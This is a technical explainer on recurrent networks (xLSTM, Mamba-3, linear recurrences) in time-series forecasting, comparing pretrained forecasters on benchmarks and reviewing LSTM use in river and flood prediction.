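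A forecaster can settle the question with a small trial that compares a zero-shot model, the seasonal naive forecast, a statistical method and, if there is enough data, an LSTM. All of them should use the same set of forecast origins and, where possible, the same covariates. If the data is public, the test period should begin after the pretrained model's release.

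## Do newer recurrent networks match transformers at forecasting?

Most pretrained forecasting models are transformers, but some of the best ones in 2026 carry a state from step to step, as an LSTM does. TiRex, released in 2025, uses a redesigned LSTM cell, and ci-proto, a family of models that took the lead on fev-bench in November 2026, uses a linear recurrence. Such models match or beat transformers of similar size on the public benchmarks. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the recurrence, because their developers also changed the training data and the way the models produce long forecasts.

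### Exponential gates and a normaliser

*xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) lists three weaknesses of the classic LSTM. It struggles to replace a stored value when a better one arrives, each cell holds only one number, and training must proceed one step at a time. The researchers, who include Hochreiter, designed two new cells to address these problems.

The sLSTM is the closer relative of the classic cell. Its gates and its candidate $\tilde c_t$ still depend on the previous output $h_{t-1}$, but the input gate, and optionally the forget gate, uses an exponential function instead of a sigmoid:

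$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \exp(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i), \qquad f_t = \exp(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f),\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad n_t = f_t \odot n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{c_t}{n_t}.
\end{aligned}$$

These gates can exceed 1, so the cell state can become very large. The normaliser $n_t$ adds up the same gate values without the candidates, and dividing by it turns the cell's content into a weighted average of all past candidates. For a single unit, with $a_t = i_t/n_t$, the division gives

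$$\frac{c_t}{n_t} = (1-a_t)\,\frac{c_{t-1}}{n_{t-1}} + a_t\,\tilde c_t,$$

which is exponential smoothing with a weight that changes at every step.

Suppose the stored average is 0.8, the normaliser is 1, the forget gate is 1 and the new candidate is −0.5. If the input gate is $e^3$, or about 20, the new average is (0.8 − 20 × 0.5)/(1 + 20) = −0.44. The input gate alone replaces 95% of the old content. A classic LSTM could do this only by closing its forget gate in the same step.

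An exponential gate equals 1 when its sum is 0, whereas a sigmoid only approaches 1. If both gates stay at 1, the cell averages everything it has received, weighting the oldest value as much as the newest. Large exponentials can overflow the computer's number range, so the program divides $c_t$ and $n_t$ by a common factor at each step, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

### A matrix memory

The mLSTM stores a matrix instead of a vector. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives its update as

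$$C_t = f_t C_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{C_t q_t}{\max(|n_t^{\top} q_t|,\,1)}.$$

The key $k_t$, value $v_t$ and query $q_t$ have the same roles as in attention. Suppose the cell stores Monday's pattern under the key (1, 0) and Tuesday's under (0, 1), with all gates at 1. The query (1, 0) then retrieves Monday's pattern exactly. If the keys overlap, the retrieved patterns mix. With keys and values of length 128, the cell holds 16,384 numbers, compared with 128 in a vector, and can keep at most 128 patterns completely separate.

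The mLSTM's gates, keys and values depend on the current input but not on $h_{t-1}$. This makes the update linear in the previous state, so training doesn't have to proceed step by step.

### Why linear recurrences can run in parallel

A linear recurrence has the form

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + b_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $b_t$ may depend on the input at step $t$ but not on the state. Two successive steps combine into one of the same form:

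$$s_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,s_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

In exponential smoothing with $a = 0.3$, for example, two steps turn the level $s_0$ into $0.49\,s_0 + 0.21\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$. The program can calculate these coefficients before it knows $s_0$, so it can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 steps takes 10 rounds. A plain RNN applies a tanh at each step, so its updates don't combine into a short formula, and the program has to calculate every state in turn.

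Mamba-2, a recurrent design from language modelling, multiplies its state by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, show how this connects recurrence with attention. Written out over all past steps, its output is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (\alpha_t \cdots \alpha_{s+1})\,(C_t^{\top} B_s)\,\gamma_s x_s.$$

Here $C_t$ acts as a query and $B_s$ as a key. The product of the factors $\alpha$ reduces the influence of older inputs, and $\gamma_s$ scales each input. During training, the program can compute this sum with large matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on graphics processors. When forecasting, it can use the recurrent form, which needs only the latest state.

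The sLSTM has no parallel form, but with optimised code from Pöppel and colleagues it is typically less than two times slower than the mLSTM.

Their language experiments also show that an LSTM benefits greatly from changes to the network around it. A stack of ordinary LSTM layers had a perplexity of 2,418. Adding normalisation and residual connections, which let each layer's input bypass the layer, improved this to 35.5, and a wider feed-forward part improved it to 26.0. The new cell's exponential gates then brought it to 17.7, and its matrix memory brought it to 13.5. Llama, a transformer of the same size, had a perplexity of 14.3.

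### What is state tracking?

State tracking means keeping a record of a condition that each new event can change. The simplest test is parity, in which the network reads 0s and 1s and has to output whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each 1 must therefore reverse the stored answer. A forecasting example is a pump with a single button that turns it on and off. Its electricity use depends on whether the button has been pressed an odd or even number of times, however long ago the presses occurred.

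Pöppel and colleagues tested several networks on such tasks. In the table, 0 is the level of random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Parity | Arithmetic with remainders | Position on a ring after a series of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| sLSTM only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mLSTM only | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Mamba | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Llama (transformer) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

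The mLSTM's forget gate is positive, so it can shrink a stored value but not reverse its sign. Linear recurrences that allow negative multipliers can do both. For example, the linear update $s_t = A_t s_{t-1}$ solves parity if $A_t$ is −1 whenever the input is 1, and 1 otherwise.

Mamba-3 does this by rotating pairs of numbers in its state through an angle that depends on the input. A half turn reverses their signs. A seventh of a turn each day brings the state back to its starting direction after a week, which is useful for a weekly cycle. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3 solved their arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, whereas Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without rotations did no better than guessing.

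### TiRex with different cores

TiRex has 35 million weights in 12 blocks, each with an sLSTM layer. It reads up to 2,048 past values in patches of 32, so the recurrence covers the history in at most 64 steps. A forecast 720 values ahead covers another 23 patches.

Many pretrained models forecast distant patches by feeding their own median forecasts back in as input, which discards the uncertainty in those forecasts. TiRex instead receives placeholders marked as missing values and updates its state at each one. Training prepares it for this by hiding random runs of consecutive patches.

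Auer and colleagues replaced the sLSTM layers and kept the patches and training procedure the same. They tested each version on the 81 GIFT-Eval tasks that did not overlap with the training data. The table gives the CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Version | All horizons | Long horizons | Short horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| sLSTM (TiRex) | 0.411 | 0.325 | 0.455 |
| One sLSTM block and 11 mLSTM blocks | 0.414 | 0.330 | 0.455 |
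| Transformer | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.461 |
| mLSTM only | 0.457 | 0.430 | 0.456 |
| sLSTM that feeds its forecasts back in | 0.445 | 0.370 | 0.471 |

Over six training runs, TiRex's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain the transformer's deficit of 0.011. But the deficit is small, and some tuning for the transformer might have reduced it, since the researchers had developed the training procedure for the sLSTM. Going back to the usual way of producing long forecasts reduced TiRex's accuracy about three times as much as replacing its core with a transformer did. On a second benchmark of 27 datasets with mostly short horizons, the differences between the three cores were within the variation between runs.

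Auer and colleagues hypothesize that TiRex does well at long horizons because the sLSTM can track states, which might help it continue periodic patterns and carry uncertainty forward. Their table gives a reason to doubt this. Transformers fail state-tracking tests at least as badly as the mLSTM does, yet at long horizons the transformer's error was only 5% higher than TiRex's, while the mLSTM's was 32% higher. A lack of state tracking can't by itself explain why the mLSTM did so much worse than the transformer.

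The identical placeholders used for future patches may be a better explanation. They make the gates, key, value and query in the first mLSTM layer the same for every future patch, so the layer's output drifts towards a fixed value and cannot keep repeating a cycle. An sLSTM's previous output feeds into its next update, so it can keep oscillating even when its input is constant. The transformer in this test received the position of each patch and had direct access to the history. This explanation also fits the finding that a single sLSTM block restored nearly all the lost accuracy, since one such layer can supply a changing signal to the others.

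### When no new observations arrive

RWKV-7, another linear recurrent network from language modelling, has a similar problem. In *HART*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained it to forecast with placeholders, and its forecasts of a synthetic wave flattened towards the mean as the horizon grew. TiRex's forecasts also collapsed on this example, but a transformer trained in the same way as RWKV-7 showed no comparable collapse.

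At each step, RWKV-7 multiplies its old state by a matrix and adds new content. Lin and colleagues compared the sizes of the matrices and the additions in the history and forecast periods. In 11 of the 12 layers, the additions were between 3% and 40% smaller in the forecast period, while the matrices were about the same size. This is consistent with old information fading and too little replacing it. But they acknowledge that the size of a matrix doesn't show which information it removes, so the measurement does not prove that the network lost useful history.

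Their own model, HART, alternates RWKV layers with attention layers that can access the history directly. On long GIFT-Eval horizons, its MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast was 0.752, compared with 0.770 for RWKV-7 alone and 0.767 for TiRex, which is almost the same size (35 million weights to HART's 36 million). Across all horizons, HART's lead over TiRex was under 1% (0.710 against 0.716). HART also did better overall than a transformer of comparable size trained under the same conditions, so recurrence and attention seem to complement each other, though the benefit is modest.

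### Does forecasting need a nonlinear recurrence?

*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026), the successor to TiRex, alternates mLSTM and sLSTM blocks and adds attention between variables so that the model can use covariates. With only sLSTM blocks, its skill on fev-bench fell from 45.5% to 45.2%, and its CRPS on GIFT-Eval rose from 0.478 to 0.480. The mixed core also trained 25% faster. But half of its blocks were still sLSTM, so the test shows only that a forecaster doesn't need nonlinear recurrence in every block.

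Other design choices mattered more than the choice of core. Removing attention between variables reduced skill on fev-bench by 9.7 percentage points. On GIFT-Eval, shortening the input from about 8,000 values to 2,000 raised the CRPS by 0.011, five times as much as changing the core did.

Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, directly dispute the view that forecasting needs a nonlinear recurrence. Their pretrained model, TempoPFN, has an entirely linear one. At each step it multiplies the state by several matrices of the form

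$$I - \beta\,k k^{\top},$$

where $k$ is a vector of length 1. With $\beta = 1$, this erases the part of the state that lies along $k$. With $\beta = 2$, it reverses that part's sign, which allows the network to track states such as parity. TempoPFN reads every value separately, without patches, and outputs the whole horizon at once. To let information from later time steps influence earlier ones, it adds each layer's final state to the next layer's starting state.

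Moroshan and colleagues trained TempoPFN only on synthetic series, including random processes whose behaviour changes abruptly and signals from audio synthesis software. It still outperformed most models trained on real data when tested on GIFT-Eval. After replacing its core with others, they concluded that its accuracy came mainly from the synthetic data.

ci-proto is stronger evidence that a linear recurrence is sufficient. It alternates Mamba-3 layers, which process each variable over time, with attention between variables at the same time step. It has no attention over time and no nonlinear recurrence. The largest of its five versions, with 167 million weights, has the highest skill on fev-bench for both point and quantile forecasts. Even the smallest, with 3.5 million weights, had a lower average quantile loss than TimesFM-3, which is nearly a hundred times as large.

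The result does not prove that Mamba-3 is the best core, because ci-proto also has its own mixture of training data and adjusts its forecasts in several ways. For example, it replaces strongly trending series with their step-to-step changes, and it makes a second forecast with all the signs reversed and averages the two. Several competing models use similar adjustments, but not the same set. Without an otherwise identical version of ci-proto that uses a transformer instead of Mamba-3, nobody can tell how much the core contributed.

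### TiRex-2 against Chronos-2

Chronos-2, a transformer, is a useful comparison for TiRex-2 because both accept several variables and covariates. The table shows the skill in quantile loss that Podest and colleagues report on fev-bench. FlowState, from IBM Research, also has a linear recurrence and is designed to handle series with different sampling rates.

| Model | Core | All tasks | Covariates known only for the past | Covariates of both kinds |
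|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Transformer | 47.3% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| TiRex-2 | Mixed xLSTM | 45.5% | 43.9% | 37.7% |
| TiRex | sLSTM | 42.6% | 40.6% | 29.9% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Transformer | 42.2% | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| Toto-1.0 | Transformer | 40.8% | 39.0% | 26.9% |
| FlowState | Linear recurrence | 39.9% | 36.8% | 30.5% |

Chronos-2 was ahead overall, and its lead was largest on the tasks that combined past covariates with others known in advance. TiRex-2 had the lower quantile loss on 51% of the tasks, but Chronos-2 won by larger margins. For point forecasts, Chronos-2 won 56% of the tasks. Chronos-2 used 2.2 times as many weights as TiRex-2 on average and took about three times as long.

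On GIFT-Eval, the order was reversed. When both models were trained on the benchmark's training data, TiRex-2 had a CRPS of 0.467 and Chronos-2 had 0.485. Without that data, TiRex-2 scored 0.478 and a version of Chronos-2 pretrained only on synthetic series scored 0.496. The type of core therefore doesn't predict which model will do better. FlowState and TiRex, both recurrent, differ by more than Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 do.

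### Staying accurate is not the same as remembering

A recurrent model can read a series indefinitely because its state never grows. Podest and colleagues fed TiRex-2 a synthetic series of up to 32 million values, about 4,000 times the longest input in its training, and its error did not drift upwards. With one helpful covariate, its mean absolute error was 0.96 after 2,000 values and 0.95 after 128,000. Chronos-2 started with a lower error of 0.77, but this rose to 2.46 after 128,000 values when the researchers removed the model's limit on input length.

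Each value in this series depended only on the previous value and a recent value of the covariate, so a model could forecast well without retaining anything from the distant past. The test shows that TiRex-2's state remains stable, which matters for a sensor that runs for years, but it does not measure how long the model can retain information.

ci-proto's developers ran a test that does. They used one household's electricity consumption, recorded every minute, and asked each model to forecast a period with a scheduled power outage. A covariate marked the outage in advance. The history contained only one earlier outage, so the model had to retain what had happened to consumption that time. TiRex-2 forecast the drop only when the earlier outage was at most a few thousand minutes back. ci-proto forecast it almost exactly from two million minutes back, or 3.8 years.

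Two million minutes of data, split into patches of 32 values, make 62,500 recurrent steps. To retain half of a stored value over that many steps, the state must keep about 99.999% of it at each step on average. An input-dependent gate can do this if it stays almost fully open during ordinary hours.

The comparison was uneven, however. The developers had fine-tuned ci-proto on inputs of up to about a million values, and some of the training series contained rare marked events that changed the target, much like the outage. TiRex-2 had no such preparation and had never trained on more than 8,192 values. The test therefore shows that a linear recurrence can learn to remember across millions of steps, but not that an sLSTM can't. The fine-tuning also lowered ci-proto's skill on fev-bench by about 1.2 percentage points.

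The transformers in the test recalled the outage only within their normal input limits, which were at most 32,768 values. Without these limits, four of the five ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor before reaching two million values. ci-proto needed 8 seconds and 21 gigabytes to read the entire history.

### The cost of each new observation

When forecasts are updated continuously, the time to add new data can matter more than the time to read the whole history once. TiRex-2 adds each new patch of 32 values to its state and discards the original data. A transformer in which each position uses only earlier ones can store the keys and values of old patches, but it must still compare every new patch with all of them, so the memory and the time per update grow with the history. Chronos-2 lets earlier positions use later ones, so it has to process its whole input again when new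 data arrives.

Podest and colleagues measured the time per forecast for one series on a single graphics processor.

| Length of history | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2, updating its state |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 values | 17.8 milliseconds | 15.5 milliseconds |
| 26,000 values | 107 milliseconds | 15.5 milliseconds |
| 210,000 values | 1.67 seconds | 15.5 milliseconds |
| 1.05 million values | 28.4 seconds | 15.5 milliseconds |

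With a history of a million values, updating TiRex-2's state was about 1,800 times faster than running Chronos-2. Most of the speedup came from reusing the state, and a smaller part from TiRex-2's more efficient core, since TiRex-2 took 2.07 seconds when it had to reread the full history. Chronos-2 normally reads only the last 8,192 values, which limits its computation but discards everything older.

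TiRex-2's compute requirement is constant only under certain conditions. The model updates its state only after a full patch, which is every 32 hours for hourly data. If a covariate's future values change, as they do with each new weather forecast, the model has to recalculate the parts of its state that used them.

Whether this matters depends mostly on how often the data arrive. A monthly sales series has a few hundred values at most, so the two models take almost the same time. A sensor that reports every second produces a million values in under 12 days, and a recurrent state then saves a lot of computation.

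## Why have LSTMs done well in river and flood forecasting?

The classic LSTM has its strongest record in hydrology. Since 2018, hydrologists have trained LSTMs to predict river flow from the weather, and these networks have often beaten established physical models, even ones calibrated separately for each river. Google's free flood forecasts, which cover more than 80 countries, grew out of this work.

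### From weather to river flow

A river's basin is the area whose water drains to a given point, and the flow past that point is the discharge. Hydrologists often divide discharge by the basin's area to express it in millimetres per day, like rainfall. A rainfall-runoff model predicts discharge from daily precipitation, temperature and solar radiation, and often from fixed traits of the basin such as elevation and soil. Most of the LSTMs in the studies below receive no past discharge measurements, so they have to estimate from the weather how much water the basin is holding.

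The simplest model of such a store is a reservoir that releases a fraction $k$ of its water each day. With precipitation $P_t$, the stored amount is

$$S_t = (1-k)\,S_{t-1} + P_t.$$

A store of water that loses a fraction $k$ of its contents at each time step and gains precipitation follows the LSTM's cell update, with a forget gate of $1-k$ and precipitation as the new content. For snow, $k$ has to change with the weather, from near 0 during frost to much larger during a thaw. A forget gate can change in this way because it depends on the current input. A lagged input is a poor substitute because the delay varies. Snow that falls in November may reach the river in April, while April rain may reach it within days.

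The standard score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which has the same formula as R-squared. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting the river's mean discharge scores 0. A model that isn't given past discharge can't score well by copying the last value, but it can still get a respectable NSE on a snow-fed river just by reproducing the average yearly cycle. Comparisons between models on the same rivers are therefore more informative than the score itself.

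### A separate network for each of 241 basins

*Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2018) tested LSTMs on 241 US basins from CAMELS, a public collection of basins with little human disturbance. The network had two layers of 20 units and used 365 days of weather data to predict one day's discharge. The benchmark was SAC-SMA, an established model of soil water, combined with a snow model and calibrated separately for each basin.

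LSTMs trained separately on each basin had a mean NSE of 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the benchmark. However, the benchmark scored −20.68 in one basin, and without that basin its mean would have been about 0.67. The median difference was 0.03 in the benchmark's favour. Training one LSTM per region and then fine-tuning it on each basin worked better, with a median NSE of 0.72 against 0.71 for the benchmark. These results show that an LSTM could match a calibrated hydrological model, but not that it was clearly better.

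Kratzert and colleagues also trained a plain RNN with about the same number of weights as the LSTM on one snowy basin. It predicted too much flow in winter and too little during the spring melt, while the LSTM followed the seasonal pattern much more closely. A similar test in a dry basin led to the same conclusion. Two basins are only an illustration, but one would expect LSTMs to have a larger advantage when the useful inputs are months old than on monthly business data, where plain RNNs did almost as well.

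### One network for 531 basins

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained a single LSTM on 531 CAMELS basins. It had 256 units and took weather data and 27 fixed traits of each basin as input. They scaled each basin's errors by the variability of its discharge so that large, wet rivers would not dominate the training.

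The table compares the average of eight LSTMs' forecasts with forecasts from hydrological models that other research groups had calibrated and run. It covers the 447 basins for which all the models had results. Peak bias is the error in the volume of the highest 2% of flows.

| Model | Calibration or training | Median NSE | Basins with NSE of 0 or less | Median peak bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | All basins together | 0.76 | 1 | −16% |
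| HBV | Each basin | 0.68 | 9 | −19% |
| mHM | Each basin | 0.67 | 7 | −19% |
| SAC-SMA | Each basin | 0.60 | 13 | −20% |
| mHM | All basins together | 0.53 | 29 | −40% |
| VIC | All basins together | 0.31 | 41 | −57% |

The hydrological models lost accuracy when one calibration was used for every basin, whereas the LSTM did well with a single set of weights. Even without averaging forecasts from several LSTMs, one LSTM had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.73. Adding basin traits as inputs raised the median NSE of the averaged forecasts from 0.64 to 0.76 across all 531 basins.

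A network could use these traits only to identify each basin. Kratzert and colleagues tested for this by adding random noise to the traits fed to the entity-aware LSTM, a variant whose input gate depends only on the traits and so stays constant over time. Accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased, which suggests that the network had learned how the traits affect runoff.

A stricter test is to predict flow in basins that supplied no training data. In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019), LSTMs did this with a median NSE of 0.69. SAC-SMA scored 0.64, even though it was calibrated on 15 years of discharge data from each of these basins, and the US government's National Water Model scored 0.58. This is much stronger evidence for LSTMs than the 2018 comparison, because the LSTM did better with less information about each river.

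### Do some cells measure snow?

In the 2018 study, one cell's value began to rise when the temperature fell below freezing and dropped quickly in the spring thaw, even though the network had never received measurements of snow on the ground. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, examined this more closely with one small LSTM for a snowy basin and another for a basin without snow.

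The researchers first estimated how many past days affected each forecast, by measuring how the output responded as the inputs moved from zero to their actual values. In the snowy basin, the number was below 20 in summer and rose through the winter to 140–150 during the melt, which reaches back roughly to the first snow. In the other basin, it peaked at a median of about 120 days in the wet season. The numbers depend on a threshold they chose by hand, but the seasonal pattern fits what hydrologists know about these basins.

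Several cells also correlated with the snow and soil water simulated by SAC-SMA and its snow model. Correlation alone is weak evidence, because almost anything with a yearly cycle will correlate with snow. The cell that correlated best with snow gives better evidence that it tracks snow, because precipitation raised its value and solar radiation lowered it, and both mattered only when temperatures were around or below freezing.

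### Flood forecasts for rivers without gauges

Only a few per cent of the world's basins have gauges, and poorer countries tend to have fewer. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a global model that Google built for such places, using data from 5,680 gauges for training and testing. One LSTM takes the past 365 days of weather as input and passes its state to a second LSTM, which takes the weather forecast for the next seven days and outputs a probability distribution of discharge for each day. The final forecast averages the medians from three separately trained networks.

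The researchers compared the LSTM with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood forecasting system, which simulates the land surface and the flow of water through rivers. They scored both systems with F1, which combines the share of predicted floods that occurred with the share of actual floods that the system predicted. A flood with a five-year return period is one that a river exceeds once every five years on average.

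| Return period | Gauges where the LSTM was better | Gauges where it was better or equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 65% |
| 2 years | 70% | 73% |
| 5 years | 60% | 73% |
| 10 years | 49% | 76% |

These figures are for same-day predictions. For floods with return periods of up to five years, the LSTM's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day predictions. The test favoured GloFAS, because its developers had calibrated it on some of the gauges, whereas the LSTM was trained without any data from the gauge or the period being tested.

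The LSTM's forecasts were still only modestly reliable in absolute terms. For five-year floods, its mean F1 score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the southwest Pacific. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.21 would mean that about four in five predicted floods did not happen and that the system missed about four in five actual floods.

LSTMs have since remained the usual choice for operational river forecasting with machine learning. *AIFL* (2026) describes another global LSTM, trained first on reconstructed past weather and then fine-tuned on archived weather forecasts. The fine-tuning matters because a model trained only on reconstructed weather has not been exposed to the errors in real forecasts.

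### Transformers and state-space models on the same rivers

Comparisons with transformers have given mixed results. *Towards Generalized Hydrological Forecasting using Transformer Models for 120-Hour Streamflow Prediction* (2024) found a transformer more accurate than an LSTM and a GRU at 125 stations, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the forecast horizon grew. All three models also received the previous 72 hours of discharge. *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2026) found the LSTM modestly more accurate and more consistent across basins. But that study used discharge simulated by the National Water Model, so it tested how well the networks reproduce another model's output. Adding information from downstream improved both networks.

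Ozer, Papp and colleagues made the most careful comparison in *RiverFormer* (November 2026). They trained a transformer on 3,616 gauges that groups the past year's weather into four-day patches and predicts the whole week at once. They also retrained Google's LSTM design on the same gauges and inputs, then tested both models on later data from 1,033 gauges.

| Model | Median NSE |
|---|---|
| RiverFormer (transformer) | 0.594 |
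| Google's published LSTM forecasts | 0.555 |
| Retrained LSTM, Muon optimiser | 0.537 |
| Retrained LSTM, original training settings | 0.446 |
| RiverMamba (state-space model, a type of linear recurrence) | 0.362 |
| GloFAS | 0.156 |

RiverFormer's lead over the retrained LSTM stayed about the same when the researchers extended the test period to May 2023. This is good evidence that river forecasting does not require recurrence, but weaker evidence that attention is inherently better. Training the LSTM with Muon, a newer optimiser, instead of the usual AdamW improved its NSE by more than the gap that remained between it and RiverFormer. The researchers did not change Google's LSTM architecture, so further tuning might have narrowed the gap. RiverFormer's lead over Google's own forecasts was within the margin of uncertainty, although Google's model had trained on more gauges and used snowfall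 data.

RiverMamba's low score is weak evidence about linear recurrences in general, because the model was designed for floods and its training gave extra weight to extreme flows.

General-purpose forecasting networks have done worse than LSTMs on rivers. *EvoBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight data-driven models on US rivers. The LSTM and GRU had a higher average NSE than the National Water Model, and the entity-aware LSTM was best in basins without gauges. General-purpose designs such as DLinear and PatchTST scored close to or below HBV, a simple hydrological model. DLinear probably did poorly partly because it outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, which can't represent interactions between them. For example, 20 mm of precipitation can cause a flood on wet soil at 10 °C but almost no runoff at −5 °C.

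Neither *RiverFormer* nor *EvoBench* tested a pretrained forecasting model such as Chronos-2. These models forecast a series mainly from its own past values, which haven't been measured on an ungauged river. On gauged rivers they could use recent discharge and weather forecasts together, but that task is easier, so it would be unfair to compare them with LSTMs that receive no past discharge.

### Flood peaks and the water balance

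LSTMs tend to underestimate the highest flows. In the 2018 study, they did so more than SAC-SMA did. The global LSTM of 2019 had a slightly smaller peak bias than the calibrated models, but it underestimated the highest flows by 16%. Sun and colleagues found that all eight data-driven models badly underpredicted floods and that the National Water Model did far better.

Much of this follows from minimising squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. If a model does this perfectly, the standard deviation of its forecasts equals the standard deviation of the actual flow multiplied by the square root of the model's NSE. For an NSE of 0.76, the ratio of the two standard deviations is 0.87. The 2019 LSTM's median ratio was 0.84, so most of its missing variability would appear in any model with the same accuracy and training objective, including a transformer.

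The bounded outputs of an LSTM also put an upper limit on its forecasts, which an unprecedented flood could exceed.

Google's model predicts a distribution, so forecasters can warn of a high flow even when it isn't the most likely outcome. Forecasters can also correct for a consistent bias by defining floods relative to the model's own history. Nearing and colleagues did this for both systems, so a model that predicted every peak 30% too low would still have received a perfect score for predicting the right events. This helps explain how their LSTM could do well on floods while *EvoBench* found large errors in the size of floods. Correct timing may be enough for a warning, but an engineer needs the actual height to know whether water will overtop a flood wall.

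Ozer and colleagues used the same observed thresholds for every model. RiverFormer had the highest F1 score for floods with return periods of 1.5 and 2 years, RiverMamba for 5 and 10 years, and GloFAS for 20 years. The 20-year result is based on only 92 flood days, and RiverMamba uses GloFAS's simulated discharge as an input, so these rankings for rare floods are uncertain.

A standard LSTM has no rule that water entering a basin must flow out, evaporate or remain in storage. It can therefore predict more runoff than the available water allows. The MC-LSTM, a variant, addresses this by building conservation of mass into the network. In their study of ungauged basins, Kratzert and colleagues found some evidence that physical constraints might improve predictions.

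But forcing a network to conserve water can make its forecasts worse when the data are wrong. *EvoBench* excludes basins whose recorded runoff exceeds their precipitation over many years, which often indicates a wrong drainage area, a faulty gauge or water piped in from elsewhere. A network that must balance the recorded water can't learn to compensate for a consistent error of this kind, as an ordinary LSTM can.

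### Which other fields have the same features?

River forecasting suits LSTMs because important inputs can be months old, the delay before they take effect varies, and the amount of stored water is not among the inputs. Thousands of basins also follow the same physical laws, so one network can learn from all of them and use each basin's traits to account for how they differ.

Soil moisture has similar features. *Prolongation of SMAP to Spatio-temporally Seamless Coverage of Continental US* (2017), which describes itself as the first use of an LSTM in hydrology, used weather data, land characteristics and a physical model's simulations to predict satellite measurements of soil moisture. The correlation between predictions and measurements exceeded 0.87 across more than 75% of the contiguous United States. LSTMs might also suit forecasts of the temperature inside a building that stores heat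 in its walls, if the forecaster has weather and heating data from many buildings but few indoor measurements.

An LSTM needs to store less information when the forecaster knows the target's recent values, as is usually the case for retail sales and electricity load. Yesterday's load already reflects much of what the network would otherwise have to infer, and last week's load can be a lagged input. The same applies to a river with a live gauge, because today's discharge contains information about how much water the basin is holding. An LSTM may still be useful in such cases.
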